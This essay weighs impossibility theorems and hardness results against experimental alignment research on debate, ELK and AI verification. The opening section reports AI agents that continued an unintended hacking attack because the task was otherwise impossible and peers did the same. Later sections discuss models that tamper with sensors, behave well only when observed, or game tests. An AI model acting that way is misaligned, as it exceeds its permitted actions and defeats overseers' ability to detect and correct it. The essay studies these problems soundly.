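# How far theoretical impossibility results should constrain empirical AI alignment research

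## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, or in accordance with what people value. A capable system is not necessarily aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the recent example of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR classed it as a misalignment incident. The AI agents recognised that nobody intended the attack but continued anyway. One of them gave two reasons: the task was otherwise impossible, and its peers were doing the same.

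Alignment researchers have a recurring disagreement about how much weight to give theory. Theorists have argued that certain approaches to alignment cannot work, or that nobody can show that they work, at least in the worst case. Some of them therefore favor the theory-first approach, in which researchers determine on paper whether a method could work for very capable AI before investing in experiments on it. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, gives a common reason for this approach: testing is crucial for finding failures, but it cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent. Researchers who take the iterative approach build imperfect methods, test them on current models and repair what breaks. They usually respond that theoretical objections often turn out to be poor guides to real systems,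 and that nobody will know until someone tries.

Neither position settles a particular case, because a correct proof may concern systems unlike any that researchers train, and a long run of good experiments may miss the failure a theorist has described.

### Supervising a system more capable than the supervisor

Human judgement enters the training of current models in several ways, such as when people supply examples to imitate or compare outputs so that training favours the ones they prefer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei pointed out in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that this becomes harder in stages. People can simply demonstrate some tasks. There are others they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip, but can still recognise when done well. For harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after seeing it, because it is too hard to follow or contains a flaw too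 subtle to notice. Training on human judgement then rewards any answer that looks right, and a capable system may find many that look right but are wrong.

Scalable oversight refers to methods by which weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable systems. It is still largely a research topic, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. Yet Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Developers seem to have begun relying on AI supervisors before anyone has established which arrangements can be trusted.

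Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even when humans cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted picture looks good to people. Some sequences produce a good picture only because they replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. A model that correctly predicts such a picture must in some sense contain the information that it is misleading, even though the picture doesn't show this. They propose training another component, the reporter, which uses the model's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can mark the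 answers only in situations they understand themselves. In those situations, a reporter that has learned to say what a human observer would believe gets the same marks as one that says what the model knows.

Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Irving and his co-authors intend honesty to be the winning strategy. In their example, the systems are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who heard no more would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge considers only the single line of argument that the two systems chose to contest, rather than every relevant consideration.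 The method rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and his co-authors prove a theorem about an idealised form of the game, but they treat that claim as an empirical question to be settled for each setting.

ELK is a problem that researchers can propose many methods to solve, whereas debate is a specific method, so a researcher who takes up debate can start building immediately.

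### Kinds of negative result

People in this dispute use the word "impossible" for results of very different strength. The strongest is an impossibility theorem, a proof that no method of a stated kind achieves a stated goal under stated assumptions. For example, no host can invite thirteen guests who were all born in different months, because there are only twelve months, but a host who lets two guests share a month can invite thirteen. Friedl (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proves that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. The theorem does not cover methods that also examine the agent's internal workings, or the more modest aim of producing an honest agent most of the time.

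A conditional hardness result is a proof that a task is infeasible if some unproved conjecture is true. Often the conjecture is that P does not equal NP, which means roughly that there are problems whose answers a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. For example, if P does not equal NP, no method can find a courier's shortest route in reasonable time for every possible set of addresses. Couriers can still plan their rounds, because real sets of addresses are rarely the hardest possible ones and a slightly longer route will do. For alignment, Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) about feed-forward neural networks, in which signals pass in one direction from input to output. Deciding whether such a network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, and so infeasible in general unless P equals NP. Großmann, who is pessimistic about alignment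 on other grounds too, cautions that these are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

Much of the argument about ELK involves counterexample objections, which are weaker than impossibility results. A counterexample objection is a plausible story in which a proposed method fails. Suppose a householder fits a better lock to the front door and a neighbour points to the open kitchen window. The neighbour has refuted the claim that the lock always keeps burglars out, but hasn't shown that no house can be secure, and the lock may still be worth having. Christiano and colleagues look for such stories deliberately, in a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a case in which it might go wrong. The case can be unlikely, but if it is logically consistent and physically possible, the strategy has to cope with it.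 They chose this demanding standard because they want methods that work even in the worst case.

Informal doubt has neither a proof nor a worked-out case behind it. For example, an experienced builder might look at the plans for an extension and say it will never stand, but be unable to name the beam that will give way. The doubt deserves some weight if the builder has a good record, but there is nothing for others to check, and an equally experienced builder may not share it.

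Theorems, hardness results and counterexamples in this field mostly concern the worst case, the hardest instance that the assumptions allow. Experiments mostly measure the average case, which is performance averaged over a stated distribution of instances. A commute may take forty minutes on average but three hours on the day the bridge closes. The average is a good enough guide for someone who can be late once a year, but someone with a flight to catch also has to plan for the bridge closing.

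The everyday example leaves out the effect of search. The system in the vault searches many plans for one that looks good to its supervisors, whereas the bridge does not close in order to make anyone late. Such a search may land on exactly the plans that the supervisors are wrong about, even if those plans are rare. An average over ordinary plans is then a poor guide to the plan the system picks. When one researcher calls an objection decisive and another calls it academic, they often disagree about how far this applies to a given AI system.

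### Alice, Bob and the missing theorems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher known for theoretical work, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (posted on the forum LessWrong on 26 December 2024) that most alignment researchers work on easy problems rather than on plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He compares the field to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

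Wentworth explains this with a story about two newcomers with computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand much better why it is hard, correctly realises that she isn't making progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same few months on debate and produces some toy but tangible outputs. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any probable bottleneck, and that when this happens across a whole field, most of the people left in it are working on whatever yields outputs. A third character, Carol, notices the hard part of ELK, which is that tampering with sensors can hide a failure from the people who would need to correct it. She sees no way to approach it, returns to an easier problem, and justifies the choice afterwards, for instance by saying that her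 work will help with near-term AI and that those systems will solve the rest.

This is persuasive as an argument about selection. If researchers with outputs stay in the field whether or not the outputs matter, then a growing number of papers on debate is weak evidence that debate will work. It is not evidence that debate will fail, and Wentworth grants that the easy things could be the right things to focus on. His verdict on Bob needs separate support, but he largely assumes it in the post and links to arguments made elsewhere. Alice's experience doesn't support it either, since a newcomer's few months without progress are grounds only for informal doubt. Wentworth himself believes that people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc do find ways to start on the hard problems, which suggests that Alice's trouble is at least partly due to her own level of skill.

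In the main reply in the comments, a commenter called this verdict on ELK and debate massively overconfident. The commenter accepted that a strong "no-go theorem" can rule out an entire class of solutions, and that ELK and debate should be dropped if the objections to them were that strong. But the commenter considered them worst-case objections, and argued that a problem that is hard in general can have a fast solution for a restricted class of cases, as the travelling salesman problem (the courier's problem above) does. The commenter cited two experimental papers, one on making language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviour and one on debate between language models, as progress that nobody would have made by treating the problems as unsolvable. Both directions might still fail, for the theorists' reasons or for others, but the commenter thought the only way to find out was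 to try them. The commenter also wanted new researchers to learn the theoretical criticisms and turn them into experiments.

According to the reply, a complete solution might also be unnecessary if a patchwork of partial methods could produce a first generation of AI systems safe enough to help with the remaining research. Cleo Nardo had set out this idea in *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* in December 2022. In one of Nardo's examples, the AI runs on an isolated computer with a narrow text channel and chooses at random among its top 1% of actions. It is penalised for large effects on the environment, and people inspect a simplified version of its network. Nardo did not know whether this combination would work, but suspected that it would be safer than any of its parts alone.

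The benefit of combining safeguards then depends on whether they fail together. Suppose that each of ten safeguards misses 30% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, all ten miss about six dangerous actions in a million, but if they all miss the same 30%, the other nine add nothing to the first. A commenter on Nardo's post objected that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases, for roughly the same reasons. Someone replied that a well-built combination should keep every guarantee that any of its parts has, so it works if any one of them works. That is fair if the parts do not interfere with one another, but it does not help in a case that defeats all of them. A counterexample to one method is therefore worth trying on the others before anyone counts them as extra protection.

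The reply's factual premise is now out of date. Friedl's theorem of June 2026 is a no-go theorem for ELK, though it covers only a limited class of methods and a goal of certainty. On debate, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) includes a lower bound, a proven minimum on the resources a protocol needs. This restricts what debate can do with limited resources but doesn't show that debate fails. For alignment more widely, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a growing body of formal impossibility results.

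A commenter in the 2024 thread also doubted that no-go theorems, or even arguments as rigorous as those of physics, would ever be produced, arguing that the constraints on a solution to alignment are loose enough to allow many solutions. The forecast about theorems has not held up. But the commenter conceded that ELK might have no solution in the worst case, and expected that a method that works for a large class of AI systems, such as neural networks, would be enough. Friedl's theorem leaves that possibility open.

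### What a person weighing an objection has to settle

Whether a theoretical objection should stop a line of experiments, redirect it or leave it unchanged depends on the answers to a few questions. They are best taken in the order below, because an answer to an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Which methods does the result cover, and which goal does it put out of their reach?
2. On what does it depend: an unproved conjecture, or a simplified picture of the AI system or of the human judge?
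3. Does the failure appear in real systems? ELK and debate both have a body of theory to set against a body of experiments.
4. If success in the worst case is out of reach, would a weaker goal be good enough?
5. Would the planned experiments reveal the failure, or could the method fail while every measurement used in development still looked good?
6. How much effort should move, and to what?

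## What fully general impossibility proofs rule out

Some theorists claim to have proved a limit on all AI systems, or on all methods of making them safe. How much such a proof rules out depends on its quantifiers, which are words such as "every", "some" and "any". For example, a proof that no single method can check every AI system leaves open whether developers can check the one they have built, just as the lack of a key that opens every lock doesn't mean that some lock has no key.

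### Rice's theorem and the perfect safety checker

Most of these proofs go back to Alan Turing's work on whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes rather than running forever. Turing showed that no program can determine this correctly for every program and input. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H returns "halts", and halts if H returns "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H returns, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

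A perfect safety checker would have to solve the same problem. Imagine a checker that examines any program and returns "unsafe" if the program would ever do some forbidden act, such as deleting a hospital's records, and "safe" otherwise. Take any program M, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs M in a sealed simulation, so that nothing M does can affect the outside world.
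2. It deletes the hospital's records.

The new program reaches the deletion only if M halts, so the checker would return "unsafe" if M halts and "safe" if M runs forever. Since M could be any program, the checker could tell for any program whether it halts, which Turing proved impossible.

The argument works for any other forbidden act. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends it to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

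Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this construction to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021; preprint 2016). They assumed that a superintelligence can simulate any other program, that its input can include any program, and that at least one of its operations harms humans. They concluded that no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether letting the superintelligence act would cause harm.

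This conclusion requires a machine that would carry out the two-step program above if given it as input. The ability to simulate any program is not enough. A computer that can run any program but has no connection to the outside world harms nobody, whatever it computes, so a checker that always returns "safe" is right about it. Whether a superintelligence would carry out that program depends on how people design it, and computability theory has no bearing on that.

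Alfonseca and his co-authors also use "busy beavers" to show how hard such questions are in practice. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it halts. At the time of their preprint, about 40 machines with only five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. This was possible even though no algorithm can settle the question for machines of every size.

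Accounts of these results often mistake a limit on general procedures for a limit on every individual system. A November 2026 essay in OpEdNews correctly explains that a universal safety checker is impossible, but also says that Turing's result can easily be turned into a proof that alignment is impossible. That doesn't follow, because a system can be aligned even if no general procedure would recognise it as aligned. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes from the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But a spreadsheet with a macro language can also run any program, and its users can still predict that it will add up a column correctly.

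### What a checker can still do

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm for certifying that a highly expressive AI behaves safely can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. Roughly, an infallible checker never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time, but developers do not need a checker with all three properties.

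Completeness is often the easiest to give up. Consider a checker that approves a program only if its text contains no instruction capable of deleting files, and otherwise returns "unknown". It returns "unknown" for the program built around M. It runs quickly and never approves a program that deletes the records, but it also fails to approve many harmless programs. A checker that always returned "unknown" would never be wrong either, but it would be useless. How useful a checker is depends on how often it reaches a verdict on the programs people want to run, and Rice's theorem implies nothing about that.

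Another objection to the impossibility proofs is that real computers have limited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs without new input it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, and someone with enough time could work out which. Gumbau Mezquita answers this with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a result in logic that restores the impossibility for a checker that must work for finite hardware of every size. For hardware of one fixed size, the question remains decidable, though answering it may take an absurd amount of computation.

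Developers can also refuse to run any program that lacks a proof of safety. The checker in Rice's theorem has to judge whatever program it receives, but a developer can write a program and its proof together. Finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it is mechanical, since each step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that an AI system can therefore write the proof even if it often produces nonsense, because a small proof checker will reject every invalid attempt. Very long proofs can be checked in the same way. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines, too many for any person to read, but a small program confirmed that it is correct.

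### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but they stress the word "arbitrary". They argue that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to align whatever system they have.

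Their main example is an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed amount of computation on each input and so always halts. Suppose people have also written a "judge function", which takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. If every input has *L* bits, alignment with the judge function is decidable, because a checker could try all 2ᴸ possible inputs. Trying them all is hardly feasible, though, because a prompt of 100 characters at 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10²⁴⁰.

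Melo and his co-authors therefore suggest running the judge function while the network is in use. If the judge function rejects an output, the system replaces it with a fixed output that the judge function accepts, so the combined system never releases a rejected output, whatever the network does. The proof takes one line and covers very large trained networks.

The guarantee is easy to lose once the network runs in a loop. A language model writes its answer piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers set a maximum length. An AI agent adds another loop by calling the model repeatedly, and a guarantee about each output does not extend to everything the agent does. Melo and his co-authors propose a counter that forces the agent to stop. They also propose a utility function *U* = *R* − *C*, where *R* is the reward for reaching a state and *C* is a cost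 that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than the counter because it stops the agent only if the agent maximises *U*, and nobody has proved that a trained agent would.

Melo and his co-authors acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge function. For ELK and debate, defining that function is nearly the whole difficulty. If anyone could write a function that reliably returned false whenever the diamond was gone from the vault, ELK would not need a reporter. Their answer to the objection from undecidability is good, but it does not solve the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors.

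Alfonseca and colleagues grant that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think this cannot help with superintelligence, because it would be written in a language able to express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because a particular program can be simple to verify even if the language also allows programs that nobody can verify. The point about the world is stronger, because proving that a system never causes harm requires a mathematical description of both harm and the system's surroundings.

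### Proofs about ordinary software

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever makes a memory error, because that is a non-trivial property of the program's behaviour. People can still prove a lot about individual programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years, and the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

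The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that the code meets them. Smith (2026) gives the total length of the proofs in the title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), they cover 239 entry points, the places where other programs can call a library, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The work also found errors that testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired faulty code and then proved the repaired version correct. Rice's theorem takes the program as given, so it does not rule out changing a program until it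 can be proved correct.

The guarantees cover only programs that do one thing at a time, run on one type of processor in a simplified model of Linux, and take inputs up to a set size. They also cover only the properties that someone wrote down. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that people must specify how software should behave before an AI system can prove that it does, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

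It is therefore a mistake to dismiss verification merely because the general problem is undecidable. But the success with libraries is only weak evidence that anyone will verify the alignment of a large AI model. Programmers can define writing outside a block of memory exactly, but nobody has defined deceiving a supervisor as exactly, and training does not structure a network's weights to make proofs about them feasible. Verification may help sooner with the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that controls which files and networks it can reach.

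### The argument from finite evidence

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, that developers can never reliably learn from a model's behaviour whether it is safe. In his example, a language model might have learned either to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Both rules fit everything the model did before that date. The date has now passed, but infinitely many rules with later dates still fit the model's behaviour.

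Another philosopher makes the same argument about training in a 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion. Developers who punish a model for misbehaving in tests hope it learns not to do bad things, but it might learn not to get caught, or to behave well only when humans can punish it. It might also learn too narrow a rule, such as not to demolish Phoenix for a solar farm, and still be willing to demolish Tucson.

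David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, a mathematical version of this argument, imply that all learning methods perform equally well on unseen cases if every possible problem is equally likely. Suppose a model has behaved well in every test and 20 untested situations remain, in each of which it could behave well or badly. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns of behavior, or about a million, and only one in which the model always behaves well. If all the patterns are equally likely, the developers have learned nothing from the tests about the untested situations. But Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, note that the conclusion no longer holds when the problems have some structure.

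The argument would equally rule out trusting a bridge. The same inspection records fit both "this bridge will carry traffic" and "this bridge will carry traffic until next Tuesday". People reasonably ignore the second possibility because they know something about steel, and because nothing would make Tuesday special. Similarly, the children discussed in the Persuasion essay receive a finite number of rewards and punishments, which fit infinitely many lessons, yet most of them learn roughly the intended one. Counting the rules that fit the evidence therefore cannot show that a model has probably learned a bad one, because that depends on which rules training tends to produce.

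The reply works less well for a system that can recognise a test. Unlike a bridge, which carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching, a capable AI system may behave differently when tested, and Arvan claims that language models can already detect when they are being tested. "Behave well when observed" is also a much less arbitrary rule than one with a date in it, since training could reward it directly.

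Evidence can change the odds between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a developer thinks a model is nine times as likely to be honest as to behave well only under observation. Either kind of model would pass every test it recognises as a test, so after a thousand passes on such tests the odds are still nine to one. Load tests on a bridge can change the odds because a weak bridge may collapse. If an engineer starts with the same odds that a bridge is sound, and a weak bridge would survive each heavy load only half the time, ten loads without a collapse raise the odds that it is sound by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

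The developer therefore needs evidence that would differ between an honest model and one that games tests. Arvan thinks that studying a model's internal workings cannot provide this evidence, but his example does not show that. If two networks of the same design would behave differently in some situation, their weights must differ, even if their past behaviour is identical. People may not be able to find or interpret the difference, and a model that continues to learn could acquire a bad rule later. These difficulties are serious, but they don't follow from the fact that infinitely many rules fit the same behaviour.

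### A claim to refute every method at once

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, claims to rule out several research programmes at once, including debate, interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) and the use of AI to help with alignment research. A universal approximator is a type of system that can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired if it is large enough, and most kinds of neural network qualify. Yao argues that every useful universal approximator is full of "catastrophes", and that debate is therefore catastrophic too, because it requires complex reasoning, which requires a universal approximator. The argument against interpretability has the same form.

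Yao's argument is weakest in its use of the word "catastrophe", which Yao defines as instability, where a tiny change in the input produces a large change in behaviour. In the most common networks, each unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged, and Yao locates the catastrophes wherever a unit switches between the two. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases, and only the slope changes at a crease. If the input to a single unit moves by 0.01 across its crease, the unit's output changes by at most 0.01. The number of creases therefore measures neither instability nor harm.

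Real instability is also distinct from harm. A program that answered every question with the same instructions for making a poison would be perfectly stable, and so perfectly safe by this standard. A good judge of a debate should change the verdict if someone inserts the word "not" into the decisive sentence. Debate needs honest arguments to win, and interpretability needs explanations accurate enough to expose a problem, but neither needs a system whose behaviour never changes abruptly.

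The definition also seems flawed because it produces implausible results. Yao calculates that over 40% of the possible inputs to a network with only 100 units and two input values are catastrophically unstable. In another example, the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, measured in units or parameters, so even a network with a single parameter would exceed the limit more than 30,000 times over. A standard that no network can meet can't help distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

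Yao concedes that neural networks are very useful in practice, and explains that ordinary inputs rarely trigger the catastrophes. If so, a network could also be useful for judging debates or interpreting another network. But adversaries can still find small changes to an input that cause a model to make serious mistakes. Debate researchers have reason to worry about this, because a debater trained to win might find such inputs for an AI judge. They can investigate it with experiments on particular judges.

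An earlier paper by the same author, *The Alignment Trap* (2025), does define safety in terms of harm, but counts a system as perfectly safe only if it causes no harm on any possible input. One result is that perfectly safe systems have "measure zero" among all the systems a given design could produce, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be perfectly safe. This does not rule out building one, because developers do not pick systems at random. The exact midpoint of a line segment also has measure zero, yet it can be constructed with a compass and ruler.

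### Whether a missing guarantee matters

The sound results in this area show that no procedure can take any AI system and always judge correctly whether it is safe, and that no finite set of behavioural tests makes it logically certain that a system will behave well in untested situations. Brcic and Yampolskiy survey more than forty proposed limits on AI and related systems, some of them unproved, and conclude that those based on deduction, such as Rice's theorem, rule out 100% guarantees of security. In their table, they describe a result on the uncontrollability of AI, from Yampolskiy's earlier work, as less than rigorous and limited to degenerate conditions.

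Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the lack of a guarantee matters a great deal. In their survey, he and Mario Brcic treat safety as a search for worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary, so a proof that no guarantee exists bears directly on that goal. They also believe AI safety research should start from the likely limits of AI and work inwards to current technology. In their view, researchers who start from current systems are always catching up with the latest results, whereas knowing the limits helps people direct their efforts and manage risk.

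A common response is that people already live without such guarantees. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. But they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because systems that learn are harder to predict. According to the OpEdNews essay, a failure of ordinary software also usually does limited damage, while a rogue AI could ruin the whole world. If an AI system faced 500 independent situations with a 1 in 500 chance of disaster in each, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

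A powerful AI system's abilities and the damage it could do are good reasons to demand more evidence about it than about a phone. Rice's theorem doesn't add to these reasons, because it applies to phone software just as much. The theorem alone justifies stopping an attempt to build a perfect checker for all AI systems. Stopping experiments on debate or ELK requires a further argument, either that these methods are likely to fail in the systems where people would use them, or that even a small chance of failure would be too much.

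## Results that depend on unproved assumptions or simplified models

Many negative results about AI are narrower than Rice's theorem because they depend on an unproved conjecture or on a simplified model of an AI system and its users. They apply to a particular system only if those assumptions hold for it.

### The travelling salesman

The commenter who defended work on ELK and debate compared alignment to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns home. The obvious method is to try every order. Thirty cities can be visited in about 2.7 × 10³² orders, so a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than eight quadrillion years.

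In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method that still always finds the shortest route. Suppose a traveller has visited a set of cities and is now in one of them. The order of the earlier visits doesn't affect the rest of the trip, so the method needs only the length of the shortest way to get this far. It records that length for every set of cities and every possible last city, and works out each entry from the entries for sets with one city fewer. With *n* cities there are about 2ⁿ sets, *n* possible last cities and *n* possible cities before the last, which makes roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. For 30 cities that is about 10¹² steps, or 16 minutes at a billion steps a second. The work still more than doubles with each extra city, and 60 cities would take about 130,000 years.

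For larger maps, researchers use methods that could be very slow in the worst case but often do well on real maps. They look for a good route and separately prove that no route can be shorter than a certain length. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route was shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was less than 0.01% too long. In May 2004 they proved that his route was the shortest, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one computer. In 2006, several of the same researchers solved an instance with 85,900 points from the layout of a computer chip.

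People can also settle for a route that is nearly the shortest. If a direct trip is never longer than a detour, a simple method guarantees a route at most twice as long as the best one:

1. Find the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. It is shorter than the best route, because removing one leg from that route leaves a network that still connects everything.
2. Walk around the network, which covers each road twice.
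3. Skip any city already visited, which can only shorten the walk.

Nicos Christofides improved the factor from 2 to 1.5 in 1976. But if a direct trip can be longer than a detour, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed factor unless P equals NP.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make a hard problem easy. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the result implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique gives. One example is dividing the members of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

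The travelling salesman problem supports the commenter's general point, since the difficulty of the hardest possible map is a poor guide to how hard the problem is for Sweden. But the researchers working on Sweden also had a lower bound on the length of the tour, so they knew before they finished how much shorter their best tour could possibly get. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far an AI system's answers are from being honest.

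RBC-Ukraine's *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку* (October 2026) ("8 quadrillion years to check") uses the same problem to support its headline claim that scientists have proved safe AI impossible. The story cites a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* without giving its authors or title. The study is probably Rice's 1953 paper, because he published his theorem in that journal and the newest result in the story dates from 1996.

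The eight quadrillion years is how long it would take to try every order of 30 cities at a billion orders a second. RBC-Ukraine adds that a quantum computer could reduce this to six months, but the Held-Karp method needs only minutes on an ordinary computer. The story's AI example has six safety parameters with ten settings each, which makes a million combinations. At the same speed, a computer could check them all in a thousandth of a second. The figures therefore show that trying every order is slow, but they are not evidence that the problem is infeasible.

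### Conjectured barriers that fell

A conditional hardness result loses its support if the conjecture behind it is false. Several conjectures that experts had trusted for decades turned out to be false in the autumn of 2026.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis set the exponent at 3 for finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm and checked the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. By 14 October, Karingula and Lovett (2026) had a simpler argument with weaker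 exponents, in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*.

Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, even if the new method adds no overhead. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers to save half the steps.

A similar thing happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* on/off switches can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with *n*, though perhaps with a smaller base than 2. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation in October 2026. But *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that no algorithm of this type gains anything on 3-SAT in general below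 about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is under 2³⁰⁰.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to prove many other problems hard. The computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look (NDTV, *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, 2026). Much of this work may survive in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more modest conjecture from 1990 is still plausible and supports the usual kind of argument. For example, it rules out algorithms that take around 2 to the power *n*⁰·⁹⁹ steps, but allows the small improvement that the refutations achieved. The speedup also has not been extended to every problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses a group of network problems,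 most of which require a connected solution, for which its authors know of no comparable algorithm.

These cases suggest that decades of failed attempts by experts to refute the assumption behind a conditional result are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that many researchers had come to regard their paper's central problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. They had tried similar approaches before without success. AI systems can now search for such algorithms much more widely, so other conjectures may be refuted too.

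A practical difficulty may remain even if the conjecture behind an impossibility result is false. For example, Großmann cites a result about verifying networks that depends on P not equalling NP, which remains an open question. If P equalled NP, the result would no longer support the objection that verifying a large network is infeasible in the worst case, but verification might still take too long to be practical. It is more useful to check whether trained networks resemble the hard cases in the proof.

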